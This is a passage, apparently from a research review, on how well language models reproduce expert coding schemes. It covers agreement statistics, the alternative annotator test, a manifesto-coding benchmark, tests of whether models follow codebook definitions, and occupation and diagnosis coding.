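Comparing a model's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other requires the same texts and the same coefficient. Agreement depends on how hard the texts are and how common each category is, so a human kappa from another corpus, or from the codebook's manual, is a poor benchmark. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked how a model had labelled 25 records of AI systems' work. The paper reports kappa, PABAK and raw agreement between the experts (92.6%), but only raw agreement between the experts and the model (95.7%). Without chance-corrected figures for the model, the three-point difference is hard to interpret. The choice of coefficient can also reverse a ranking. In one comparison in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, a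 model had lower raw agreement than the human pair (74.8% against 79.2%) but a higher alpha (0.602 against 0.585).

The number of raters behind each label matters just as much. Suppose three experts and a model each judge a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another. Two experts agree with each other on 68% of texts (0.8² + 0.2²). The majority of the three is right 89.6% of the time, so the model agrees with the majority on 74%. The model appears six points better than an expert, although it has the same skill. If the study instead scores each expert against a majority that includes that expert's own vote, the experts reach 84% and the model appears ten points worse. A fair comparison uses the model's average agreement with each single expert and the average agreement between pairs of experts, both of which are 68% here.

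What counts as good agreement also depends on which people the models are compared with. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, on every class of evaluation, the models agreed with the senior researcher more closely than the linguists in training did. Outperforming trainees is a lower standard than agreeing as closely as a second senior researcher would.

Agreement figures need confidence intervals, and those for kappa are wide when categories are uneven. In the table of 1,000 texts, the 95% interval for raw agreement is 92.5% to 95.5%, but the interval for kappa is about 0.44 to 0.66 because its formula divides by 1 − *P*ₑ, which is only 0.13. With 100 texts, the kappa interval would be 0.20 to 0.90. Since the model and the experts label the same texts, a researcher should compute an interval for the difference between the two coefficients, for instance by bootstrapping, which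 means repeatedly sampling the texts at random with replacement and recalculating both coefficients each time.

### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a model may replace human annotators. Calderon and colleagues require at least three people to have labelled the same texts and recommend using 50 to 100 texts.

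The test sets aside one annotator at a time and checks whether that person's labels or the model's are closer to those of the others. Suppose experts 1 and 2 code a manifesto sentence as 504, expert 3 codes it as 503, and the model assigns 504. When expert 3 is set aside, the model matches both other experts and expert 3 matches neither, so the model wins. When expert 1 is set aside, the other labels are 504 and 503. The model and expert 1 each match one of them, and this tie counts in favour of both.

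Over all the texts, this gives two shares for each annotator *j*. The model's share, *ρ*ᶠ, is how often it did at least as well as the annotator, and *ρ*ʰ is how often the annotator did at least as well as the model. A paired *t*-test then checks whether

*ρ*ᶠ > *ρ*ʰ − *ε*

where *ε* is an allowance for the model being cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Because there is one test per annotator, they apply a correction (the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure) that keeps the expected share of false wins at 5% or less. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. To compare models, they average *ρ*ᶠ over the annotators, which gives the chance that a model does at least as well as a randomly chosen person.

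They tried the test with six 2024 models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results varied between parts of the same task. For example, all the models passed on the colours of skin lesions but struggled with their shape.

The procedure assumes that the remaining annotators approximate the truth well, so it cannot detect a mistake that the experts share. It also weights all annotators equally unless the researcher assigns quality weights. The standard form counts only exact matches, but researchers may replace the alignment score with one that suits their task, and hierarchical F1 would be a natural choice for nested codes.

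### What a pass is worth

The allowance *ε* decides many results. Suppose that on 100 texts a model does better than each of three experts on 12, worse on 18 and equally well on 70. Then *ρ*ᶠ is 0.82 and *ρ*ʰ is 0.88. With *ε* at 0.2 the model passes easily, although it did worse than each expert more often than it did better. With *ε* at 0.1 it fails. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when *ε* exceeded 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. They accept any value that a researcher can justify. Their rule of thumb is most lenient when the annotators are experts, because experts cost the most. That makes sense for saving money but less so for medical coding, where people hire experts because mistakes are serious.

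Ties can make the test too easy to pass when categories are uneven. In one dataset, experts rated the consistency of summaries on a five-point scale and gave 89% of them the top mark. A program that always answers "5" would tie on at least 89% of the items and pass. Calderon and colleagues correct for this by weighting each text by the inverse of how common its majority label is, much as balanced accuracy does. Ties also arise when there are many categories and annotators often disagree, because the model and the excluded person will often both match nobody. In their simulations, adding categories made the test easier to pass when annotators were unreliable (a kappa of about 0.4 or less). A project with 390 occupation codes and short job descriptions could have this problem, and a score with partial credit would break some of the ties. Weak annotators also make a model look good, so Calderon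 and colleagues ask researchers always to report how well the humans agreed.

Trying many models and prompts weakens the test further. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic grading in economics and medicine, applied it to 103 grading criteria. For 90 of them, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. But the study tried about 56 combinations for each criterion, and only 42% of all 5,787 passed, so some probably passed by chance. A project that picks its prompt this way should repeat the test on new texts with the prompt it picked.

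Requiring the same people throughout rules out many datasets. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators each rated only ten pairs, which left the individual tests too weak to be informative. Omar and colleagues, who include the three inventors of the original test, found that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet its requirements. Their replacement test draws three human labels for each text, swaps one at random for the model's, and compares alpha before and after over many bootstrap samples. The model passes if, in 95% of the samples, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − alpha). The permitted loss therefore shrinks as human agreement rises, from 0.04 at a human alpha of 0.60 to 0.01 at 0.90. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) had already proposed inserting the model into the human panel, but its test checks whether the model is indistinguishable from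 a person, so a model that raises agreement can fail.

With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 18 models from 2024 to 2026 passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The task mattered more than the model. All 11 models tested on star ratings for restaurant reviews passed, and human alpha there was 0.72. No model passed on rating how lonely a writer sounds, where human alpha was 0.90 and adding even the best model to the panel lowered alpha to 0.61.

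Only one of the datasets, a set of images, came with independent correct answers. On that dataset, 8 of the 9 model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. When human agreement is close to zero, however, a model that answers at random can pass, because it does no worse than the people. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test if human alpha is below 0.2. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, human alpha was below 0.2 for one of the classes.

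## How closely do current models reproduce an established coding scheme?

The Manifesto Project's scheme is a demanding test of hierarchical labelling because its rules often depart from the ordinary meaning of the category titles. Models have to follow the scheme as it stands, since political scientists use the resulting codes to compare parties. Li and Fang built ManifestoBench to measure how well language models do this.

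### The benchmark

ManifestoBench has 150,000 quasi-sentences from 513 manifestos issued by parties in 48 countries between 2018 and 2025. The texts are in their 32 original languages, and only a fifth are in English.

Since the sample represents the codes roughly evenly, its scores don't estimate accuracy on a whole manifesto, and trivial methods score very low. Random guessing matches the reference 1.8% of the time, and always giving the same code matches it at most 3.3% of the time.

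Li and Fang tested one cheap and one stronger model each from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Mistral. The cheap models coded all 150,000 quasi-sentences, and all eight models coded the same 30,000. The models ran with little or no reasoning, the intermediate steps a model can write out before it answers. More capable models were already on sale in late 2026, so the scores are not an upper limit on what models can do.

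The prompt doesn't contain the full definitions from the project's handbook. In pilot runs, attaching the whole handbook made the prompt much longer without improving the answers.

### Exact codes and domains

The table shows the results on the 30,000 shared quasi-sentences, in percent. The last two columns split the errors into within-branch errors (right domain, wrong code) and the rest, which are cross-branch errors except for a few unusable answers.

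| Model | Exact accuracy | Domain accuracy | Macro F1 | Right domain, wrong code | Wrong domain or no valid code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 34.1 | 53.4 | 29.8 | 19.3 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.1 | 61.7 | 41.0 | 17.5 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 31.9 | 56.6 | 26.0 | 24.7 | 43.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.4 | 65.4 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 34.6 |
| Qwen Flash | 30.7 | 54.6 | 25.7 | 23.9 | 45.4 |
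| Qwen3.8 Max | 41.3 | 61.9 | 35.3 | 20.6 | 38.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.0 | 38.1 | 16.3 | 17.1 | 61.9 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 30.9 | 53.1 | 26.9 | 22.2 | 46.9 |

In *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, even the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gives the reference code for fewer than half of the sentences. Despite the paper's title, roughly two thirds of errors are in the wrong domain for most models, and 78% are for Mistral Small. Macro F1 is lower than exact accuracy for every model, so the models do badly on some codes even in a sample that gives rare codes extra weight.

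The stronger Gemini and Mistral models improved on different parts of the task. When Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right domain, it also chose the right code 74% of the time, compared with 56% for the cheaper Gemini model. The stronger Mistral model improved mostly at choosing the domain, where accuracy rose from 38% to 53%. Its share of right codes within correct domains rose only from 55% to 58%.

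All eight models were most accurate on Welfare and Quality of Life, with exact accuracies between 43% and 68%. The gap between domain and exact accuracy was widest in Economy, at 28 to 46 points. Economy has 16 codes, more than any other domain, and several are closely related, such as 408 (economic goals) and 410 (economic growth).

The four cheap models were about as accurate on the other languages combined as on English. Three were 0.1 to 1.3 points more accurate, and Mistral Small was 3 points less accurate. Accuracy varied more between individual languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the right domain equally often for French and Greek sentences (about 63%), but the right code for 44.5% of the French ones and only 32.6% of the Greek ones. The Greek sentences come from 13 manifestos in one country, and the project assigns coders by country, so the gap could reflect the habits of a few coders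 rather than the language. It could also reflect the mix of codes, which differs between languages.

### Anti-growth or environmental protection?

The most frequent confusion for all eight models was coding 416 (anti-growth economy) as 501 (environmental protection). For three of the four companies, the stronger model made this error more often.

| Company | Cheap model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
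| OpenAI | 50.6% | 60.8% |
| Google | 45.5% | 64.2% |
| Alibaba | 37.7% | 60.2% |
| Mistral | 40.2% | 39.7% |

The percentages are the share of sentences coded 416 that the model labelled 501. Category 416 belongs to Economy and 501 to Welfare and Quality of Life, so this is a cross-branch error and gets no partial credit, although the two subjects are close.

One possible reason is the reference labels. The Manifesto Project's coders know which party wrote the text. *Using Language Models to evaluate annotation bias in the Manifesto Project Corpus*, a University of Gothenburg thesis, reports classifier results suggesting that coders use "anti-growth economy" for passages about sustainability more often when a green party wrote them, though other parties' passages have similar content. A model that sees one sentence without the party's name can't reproduce that habit. The title "anti-growth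 economy" also doesn't suggest sustainability to a reader without the handbook, and a more capable model may be better at noticing that a sentence is about the environment. It is unknown how many of the 416 sentences in ManifestoBench this affects.

Other confusions look more like mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite labelled 34% of the sentences about economic growth (410) as 408, although the codebook reserves 408 for statements that fit no more precise code and the prompt includes a rule to choose the specific code. GPT-5.4-nano gave 39% of the sentences under 305 (political authority) the code 000, for no political content. Code 305 covers claims about which party is competent to govern, which can easily look like empty campaign talk.

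Qwen Flash labelled 27% of the sentences about incentives for firms (402) as market regulation (403). Both codes are in the same branch, but 402 counts as right and 403 as left, so the error moves a party in the wrong direction on the left–right scale, as confusing 504 with 505 does.

### What happens when the model knows the domain

Li and Fang ran the four cheap models on the same 30,000 sentences under four conditions to find out how much of the difficulty lies in choosing the domain. The first condition is the flat prompt. In the second, the model names a domain and then a code. In the third, the prompt gives the correct domain but still lists all 56 titles. The fourth also gives the correct domain but lists only that domain's codes. The figures are exact accuracy in percent.

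| Model | Flat prompt | Domain, then code | Correct domain, all 56 titles | Correct domain, only its codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 34.1 | 35.3 | 41.7 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 31.9 | 34.0 | 49.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen Flash | 30.7 | 31.5 | 42.7 | 53.3 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20.9 | 29.6 | 45.9 | 50.2 |

Supplying the domain helped far more than asking the model to work it out first, and the way the prompt supplied it also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gained 18 points from being told the domain and only 3 more from a list shortened to that domain's codes. GPT-5.4-nano gained under 8 points from being told the domain and nearly 14 more from the shorter list, so it evidently did not make full use of the domain when the prompt listed all 56 titles. A control on 5,000 sentences, which gave both versions of the prompt the same limit on answer length, showed the same pattern.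 A project that already knows the domain would therefore do better to remove the other codes from the list, which takes no extra work and doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

The last column also allows an estimate of how closely errors at the two levels are linked. GPT-5.4-nano found the domain unaided for 53.4% of the sentences and gave the right code for 64% of those. Suppose that it does equally well on those sentences when the prompt supplies the domain. Its overall 55.4% then implies that it codes only about 46% of the remaining sentences correctly:

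0.554 = 0.534 × 0.64 + 0.466 × 0.46

If the shorter list also helped on the sentences the model had already placed in the right domain, the figure for the others is even lower. The same calculation for the other three models gives 47% to 50% on the sentences whose domain they had got wrong, compared with 55% to 56% on those whose domain they had got right.

If errors at the two levels were unrelated, the two groups would have about the same accuracy. Vague sentences are one likely cause of the link between the errors, because a sentence that doesn't make its domain clear often doesn't make its code clear either. Mistaken reference labels are another. If a coder mistakenly put a sentence about clean rivers under Economy, a model told that the domain is Economy has to choose among 16 codes, none of which fit.

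About half of the codes in the last column are still wrong. A program that always chose the most common code in the supplied domain would be right 22.7% of the time, so the models are using the sentence, but they don't reliably distinguish between codes in the same domain.

### Reasoning, randomness and the order of the list

Raising the setting that controls how much a model reasons improved exact accuracy by less than 3 points for three of the four cheap models (0.8 for GPT-5.4-nano, 2.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 2.4 for Qwen Flash). Mistral Small gained 13.6 points and reached 34.6%, more than the larger Mistral Medium at 30.9%. Before the increase, the Mistral models did no reasoning while the others did a little, so most of the benefit may come from the first small amount of reasoning. In a comparison with equal limits on answer length, Qwen Flash's domain accuracy fell by almost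 a point as its exact accuracy rose.

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Li and Fang compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 for three of the cheap models, each at low and high reasoning. Exact accuracy changed by less than one point in all six comparisons, but 24% to 36% of the labels changed. The clearest case was Qwen Flash at low reasoning, which had an accuracy of 30.90% at one temperature and 30.91% at the other, although 23.6% of its labels differed. About as many sentences went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and others went from one wrong code to another.

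A researcher who collects all the sentences coded as welfare expansion would get a noticeably different set from a second run with the same accuracy. Each temperature setting ran only once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of temperature from ordinary variation between runs. Reversing the order of the codes within each domain had a similar effect on GPT-5.4-nano, changing 24% of its answers on 5,000 sentences and moving accuracy by 0.3 points.

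Most errors repeat from run to run, though. Qwen Flash gave the same answer in both runs for 76% of the sentences. At most 31% of all sentences can have the right answer, so at least 45% got the same wrong answer twice. Taking a vote across many runs would not correct those errors.

### A classifier trained on the project's own codings

The Manifesto Project reports that it has published more than 1.8 million expert-coded statements. It used about 1.6 million of them to train ManifestoBERTa, a multilingual language model from before the chatbot era with an added layer that outputs one of the project's 56 codes. The model learned from these examples how the project's coders applied the codes, which a list of code titles cannot convey.

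For a fair comparison, Li and Fang removed every manifesto in ManifestoBERTa's training release and every sentence that appeared word for word in that release. On the remaining 51,716 sentences, ManifestoBERTa had an exact accuracy of 51.9%, a domain accuracy of 67.9% and a macro F1 of 47.0. The best of the four cheap language models, GPT-5.4-nano, had an exact accuracy of 33.7% on the same sentences.

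They report no scores for the stronger models on this set, but the cheap models' accuracy on it was within a point of their accuracy on the 30,000 shared sentences, which suggests that the two sets are about equally hard. If they are, Gemini 3.8 Flash, with only eight examples in its prompt, comes within four points of a classifier trained on 1.6 million labelled examples, at 48.4%. Specialised training still gives a clear advantage over cheap general models. *Rethinking Scale* (Carammia, Iacus and Porro, 2024) had found something similar in tasks such as sorting questions from the European Parliament into policy areas, where small open models matched or beat GPT-4 after further training.

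The Manifesto Project tested ManifestoBERTa on 199,046 statements from 198 manifestos held out of training. Accuracy was 57%, about five points higher than on ManifestoBench, but macro F1 was slightly lower, at 45. Much of the difference is probably because the held-out statements kept the natural mix of codes, and the classifier does better on common codes. The two tests also used different manifestos.

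A second version of the classifier, which also reads the surrounding sentences, reached 64% accuracy and a macro F1 of 53. The models in ManifestoBench don't see those sentences. The seven-point gain over the first version roughly indicates how much that context helps a classifier that can use it.

### How often people match the master coding

An exact accuracy of 48% is close to what trained people achieved on one of two test excerpts and below what they achieved on the other. In an experiment by Mikhaylov and colleagues, test coders worked on two short excerpts that the project uses for instruction, one from a British manifesto and one from a New Zealand manifesto, each with a "master" coding by the project. Li and Fang recalculated the results from the published data. The 17 coders of the British excerpt matched the master code for an average of 47.4% of its 107 units, and the 12 coders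 of the New Zealand excerpt matched it for an average of 60.0% of its 72 units. The median kappas were 0.43 and 0.54, respectively.

It is tempting to conclude that Gemini 3.8 Flash codes about as well as a trained person. The comparison is too loose for that, for reasons that point in different directions:

- The test coders were volunteers who took an online test, and the project's country experts may be more accurate.
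- The coders read a continuous passage in English, while the models saw isolated sentences in 32 languages.
- With only 107 and 72 units, a few odd sentences can move the average by several points. Excerpts chosen for teaching may also contain more hard cases than an ordinary manifesto does.
- The excerpts have their own mix of codes, and ManifestoBench deliberately contains many rare ones.
- The master coding is the project's considered answer, while most labels in ManifestoBench come from one coder. A person or model of equal skill would probably match the single coder less often.

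The human figures show that 100% is the wrong standard for this scheme. If the reference labels are right only 60% of the time, a model that always gave the right code would score 60%. Li and Fang note that a real comparison would need several coders to label a sample of the benchmark itself.

Agreement on single sentences is also a stricter test than agreement on a party's position, so a model can place a party well on an issue even if it can't reproduce the codes of individual sentences. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026), in the American Journal of Political Science, describes language models' estimates of policy positions as expert-quality. The exception was decentralisation, where the models' scores diverged from the experts' because parties avoid stating unpopular positions in their manifestos.

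### Do models follow the definitions?

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies three possible causes when a model's code differs from the reference: the model failed to apply a clear rule, the codebook doesn't settle the case, or the reference label is ambiguous or inconsistent with the codebook. An accuracy score can't distinguish these causes. It also can't show whether the model got a correct answer by applying the codebook or by relying on what it already associated with the label's name.

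Halterman and Keith (2025), in *Codebook LLMs*, use the word "protest" to show why a model needs to follow a codebook's own definitions. One American dataset excludes labour strikes from its definition, while another coding scheme includes them. A model that relies on its general idea of a protest will give the same labels under both codebooks, so it will be wrong under at least one.

Some tests change the codebook and check whether the model's answers change with it. One replaces the informative label names with names such as "LABEL_1" and keeps the definitions. Another shuffles the names so that each definition appears under the wrong one. A model that follows the definitions should do as well as before in both tests. A third test adds a rule that a category doesn't apply if the text mentions an elephant, and adds a sentence about elephants to some of the texts. The model should reject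 the category only when both the rule and the elephant are present.

Halterman and Keith ran these three tests on two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. Both models did worse when the label names were generic or shuffled, and both did badly on the elephant test. With the clarifications and examples removed, Mistral-7B did better when it saw only the label names than when it also saw the definitions, which casts particular doubt on the idea that models use definitions.

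On English manifestos, the two models had weighted F1 scores between 0.14 and 0.21 with a 142-category version of the scheme. The researchers had hoped to exceed 0.7 on their tasks. Mistral-7B reached 0.38 after further training on 8,081 coded sentences. The researchers also checked 62 of its answers from before this training by hand. The model was right in 11% of cases, broke the instructions on allowed labels in 45%, and misread the text or the categories in 29%. The researchers judged the reference label wrong in 8%. In one case, the model labeled a sentence about education funding as welfare expansion "(or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)", although the codebook excludes education from the welfare category.

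These models are very small and much less capable than those in ManifestoBench, where even the cheapest models almost never gave an invalid code. Their scores are therefore out of date, but the tests are still useful, because a more capable model could also score well by relying on category names that happen to match the definitions. Li and Fang did not run such tests, and since their prompt leaves out most of the definitions, their results can't show whether the stronger models would follow them.

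*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) extends the approach to prompts with labelled examples. It reassigns the definitions and the examples separately, so a model's answer shows which of the two it followed. It repeats the test after fine-tuning to check whether models that score better also follow the definitions more closely. A project can run the simplest version by swapping the definitions of two categories that models often confuse, such as 503 and 504, and counting how many answers switch accordingly.

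Halterman and Keith (2026) argue in *What is a protest anyway?* that defining the category is still a primary concern now that researchers use language models for classification.

### Changing the taxonomy to suit the model

If models rely on label names, one could change the names. In *Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies*, Golde, Jedema and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a whole taxonomy and asked it to return a new path for every old one. The model could rename categories, move them to other parents, merge them or insert new levels. Software then discarded any path that didn't match the original taxonomy, except those with typing errors, which a person corrected. The texts kept their labels under the new names, so no one had to code them again.

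The researchers then trained a small classifier on each version of three public collections and measured macro F1.

| Collection | Original taxonomy | Best rewritten taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 0.457 | 0.475 |
| Book descriptions | 0.583 | 0.612 |
| Research papers | 0.785 | 0.802 |

The gains are consistent but small, considering how much the model changed the taxonomy. On the research papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with 152 categories, renamed 126, moved 138 to a different parent and added 82 intermediate ones. If macro F1 also covers the new categories, part of the gain may come from averaging over a different set of categories.

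In a control experiment, Golde and colleagues replaced every label with a code for its position, such as 1.10.20. Average macro F1 fell from 0.608 to 0.542, even though the classifier had thousands of labelled texts to learn from. This fits the shuffled-name tests and suggests that bad category names reduce accuracy even after training. But nobody checked whether the rewritten categories still meant the same as the originals, and the experiment used small trained classifiers, so it doesn't show that a prompted language model would gain as much from the rewriting.

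Researchers use the manifesto codes to compare parties across decades and countries, so merging or redefining a category would disrupt those comparisons. The same objection applies to Mikhaylov and colleagues' advice to simplify the scheme, which they gave to help human coders.

A project can still reword category titles in the prompt without changing the scheme. For example, the prompt could list 416 under a longer title that mentions sustainability, and software could record that answer as 416. Li and Fang tried longer category descriptions in their pilot runs but did not report the scores.

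## Does the same pattern hold for occupations, diagnoses and AI risks?

On the manifesto sentences, the strongest model assigned the reference code less than half the time, and for most models about two thirds of the errors were in the wrong domain. One benchmark can't show whether this pattern comes from the models or from the manifesto scheme. Researchers have run similar comparisons on job descriptions and medical records and, on a much smaller scale, on AI laws and reports of AI incidents.

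### Occupation codes, digit by digit

Langezaal and colleagues tested the occupation coder OPERAG on AsiaLymph's job entries, 36,062 of which had a usable expert code. To find 30 candidates, OPERAG compares embeddings of the job entry (title, tasks, employer and the employer's main product) with embeddings of 523 index entries. Embeddings are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, then applies coding rules to narrow the 30 to five and the five to one. OPERAG runs these last two steps five times and keeps the most frequent answer. The model is small enough for consumer hardware, which matters because many studies can't send participants' data to an outside company.

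The table shows the results by digit. CASCOT, a text-matching program, was the best of three older tools in the comparison.

| Digits correct | OPERAG accuracy | Conditional accuracy | OPERAG macro F1 | CASCOT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70.7% | – | 0.70 | 58.1% |
| First two | 64.7% | 0.92 | 0.50 | 51.4% |
| First three | 55.8% | 0.86 | 0.46 | 33.3% |
| All four | 42.6% | 0.76 | 0.39 | 26.0% |

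Of OPERAG's wrong codes, 51% went wrong at the first digit, 10% at the second, 16% at the third and 23% at the fourth. First-digit errors are again the largest group, but their share is smaller than on the manifestos, where a path has only two steps. Conditional accuracy falls at every digit, even though the vaguest entries should drop out early and leave easier ones.

CASCOT used only job titles, so part of OPERAG's lead comes from reading more of each entry. According to Langezaal and colleagues, tools trained on expert-coded jobs reach 46% to 79% on entries from the dataset they were trained on, but only 17% to 26% on entries from elsewhere.

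The index search found the expert's code among its 30 entries for 87.8% of jobs. The code was still among the model's five candidates for 69.4% of jobs, and it was the final answer for 42.6%. The expert's code was lost most often in the last step, which is also the hardest because the five candidates are often near-duplicates. The nearest index entry alone was right for 34.5% of jobs and the first code on the model's shortlist for 41.4%, so the final choice and the vote added only about one point. Most of OPERAG's advantage over CASCOT was already present after the search step, before Qwen3-14B was used.

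### Five codes and a third of the errors

Accuracy varied widely between occupations. It was 95.1% for primary school teachers and 83.5% for medical doctors, but bookkeepers were among the hardest to code. OPERAG gave the expert's code to only 2.3% of them, roughly 14 of about 600. It coded 55.5% as accounting clerks, 20.2% as accountants and 7.3% as finance managers, so it put most bookkeepers in one of three other major groups.

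A few common codes account for a large share of the errors:

| Expert's code | Share of all entries | OPERAG accuracy | Most frequent wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6110, market gardeners and crop growers | 7.1% | 3.9% | 6111, field crop and vegetable growers |
| 3439, other administrative associate professionals | 4.9% | 1.5% | 1222, production managers in manufacturing |
| 1210, directors and chief executives | 2.6% | 2.3% | 1314, managers of small shops and wholesalers |
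| 3433, bookkeepers | 1.7% | 2.3% | 4121, accounting and bookkeeping clerks |
| 4111, stenographers and typists | 1.6% | 4.8% | 4100, office clerks |

These five codes cover 18% of the entries and 30% of the errors. OPERAG is right on 51% of the remaining entries. That figure overstates its overall accuracy, because the excluded codes were chosen for their bad results, but it shows that few occupations have accuracy close to the 42.6% average.

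The mismatch in the first row is hardly a mistake. The experts stopped at the broader code for crop growers, and OPERAG went one digit further in 47% of these cases. This mismatch accounts for about a quarter of the accuracy lost at the fourth digit. For other jobs, OPERAG stopped too early. It gave 29% of car, taxi and van drivers the general code for motor-vehicle drivers, and 42% of the mechanics who repair farm and industrial machines the general code for machinery mechanics. Exact accuracy counts both kinds of mismatch as errors, but a project could remove many of them by telling the model when its human coders stop at a broader code.

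OPERAG's macro F1 was comparable to its accuracy or marginally lower at the first and fourth digits, but at the second it was 0.50 against an accuracy of 64.7%, which isn't a marginal gap. Langezaal and colleagues write that macro F1 was comparable or marginally lower at every level, and conclude that OPERAG doesn't favour common codes. At the fourth digit, 55 rare codes had an F1 of zero. If macro F1 at that level covers the 389 codes in the data, the other 334 have an average F1 of about 0.45.

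### How near is that to a human coder?

Langezaal and colleagues describe OPERAG's accuracy of 42.6% as approaching that of human coders, because pairs of AsiaLymph's coding centres agreed on 51% to 56% of entries at four digits. But the two figures measure different things. The human figure is the agreement between two first-round coders, while the model's is its agreement with the final label, after a third expert had settled the disputes.

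If that third expert always chose one of the pair's two codes, an average first-round coder would match the final label on all the entries where the pair agreed and half of the others. That is 75% to 78% of entries, more than 30 percentage points above OPERAG. This comparison favours the humans, because their own codes went into the final label. A fair comparison would score OPERAG against each centre's original codes. The model also read English translations while the coders had the original Chinese, so the comparison does not isolate coding skill.

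### What the codes are for

OPERAG's overall agreement with the experts on workers' exposure to hazards is 90% to 99%, but its codes miss more than a quarter of the jobs exposed to aromatic solvents. The harm to a study depends on both the exposed jobs the model misses and the unexposed jobs it labels as exposed.

Suppose that an exposure truly doubles the risk of an illness, that the experts' codes are right, and that the model errs equally often for sick and healthy people. Let *p* be the share of truly exposed people among those the model's codes class as exposed, and *q* the share among those they class as unexposed. A study using the model's codes would then find a risk ratio of

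(1 + *p*) / (1 + *q*)

instead of 2. Langezaal and colleagues' figures are enough to calculate *p* and *q*, if each job entry stands for one person.

| Exposure | Agreement, all entries | Agreement, exposed entries | Risk ratio the study would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicides | 98.6% | 97.7% | 1.90 |
| Mineral dust | 91.7% | 90.1% | 1.77 |
| Aromatic solvents | 89.9% | 72.7% | 1.69 |
| Chlorinated solvents | 93.9% | 76.2% | 1.66 |

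Overall agreement doesn't predict how much labelling errors distort the result. Agreement is higher for chlorinated solvents than for mineral dust, but the distortion is greater because exposure to solvents is rarer, so false alarms make up a larger part of the group classed as exposed. Langezaal and colleagues also report PABAK, but that is only raw agreement on another scale.

The herbicide row shows the opposite of the bookkeeper problem. OPERAG's herbicide estimates are nearly perfect even though it matched only 23.3% of the experts' codes for skilled farm and fishery workers, its second-worst result among the major groups. This is presumably because most of the farming codes it confuses carry the same exposure. OPERAG may therefore be good enough for a study of pesticides, but researchers could not use it to count bookkeepers.

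### Diagnoses: remembering the code

OPERAG doesn't need to recall codes from memory, because its prompt includes the index entries. Without such a list, a model can understand a job correctly and still give the wrong code. In *A Multi-Stage Framework with Taxonomy-Guided Reasoning for Occupation Classification*, Achananuparp and Lim (2025) tested how well seven models recalled codes from a US scheme with 1,016 specific occupations. They gave each model an occupation's title and asked for the code, or the reverse. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 92% over all the tasks, and Llama 3 8B, a small open model, averaged 28%. After adjusting for the model and the type of question, accuracy was about 31 points lower for eight-digit codes than for two-digit ones.

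Models have to rely more on memory for diagnoses, because a list of ICD-10-CM's 72,000 billable codes is too long for most prompts. *Evaluating Hierarchical Clinical Document Classification Using Reasoning-Based LLMs* (Mustafa, Naseem and Rahimi Azghadi, 2025) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 without giving them a list. The models were asked for the main diagnosis and all secondary ones in 1,500 discharge summaries, the reports that hospitals write when a patient leaves. The summaries came from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of anonymised hospital records. The answers were scored at three levels, such as I25 (chronic ischaemic heart disease), I25.4 (aneurysm and dissection of a coronary artery) and I25.42 (dissection alone). The table gives the average F1 over all diagnoses, in percent, for five of the models.

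| Model | Category (I25) | Subcategory (I25.4) | Full code (I25.42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1 | 27.4 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 31.4 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 21.5 | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| o3-mini | 21.3 | 12.2 | 7.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17.3 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

Every model's score drops more between category and subcategory than at the last step. Scores are already low at the broadest of the three levels, so failing to recall the last few characters of a code explains only part of the problem. For comparison, Mustafa and colleagues cite a study in which human coders agreed on up to 87% of main diagnoses at category level.

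The models were at a disadvantage because they never read the summaries' sentences. Software had reduced each summary to a list of medical terms, with a count for each term and a note of whether the text affirmed or denied it. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 16.3% at category level for main diagnoses. These scores are harder to interpret because the researchers selected summaries using ten frequent codes and report a score for each, but three of those codes never occur as a main diagnosis in the data.

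Models did as badly or worse in other tests without a code list. In *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*, GPT-4.1 coded 958 hospital admissions and found 18% of the reference subcategories. It proposed about 137 codes per admission, while the reference had nine. Letting the model name the diagnoses and then searching the official list for matching codes raised the share to only 21%. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, tested three small open medical models on 200 admissions, and none had a micro F1 above 2%.

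### What training and shortlists change

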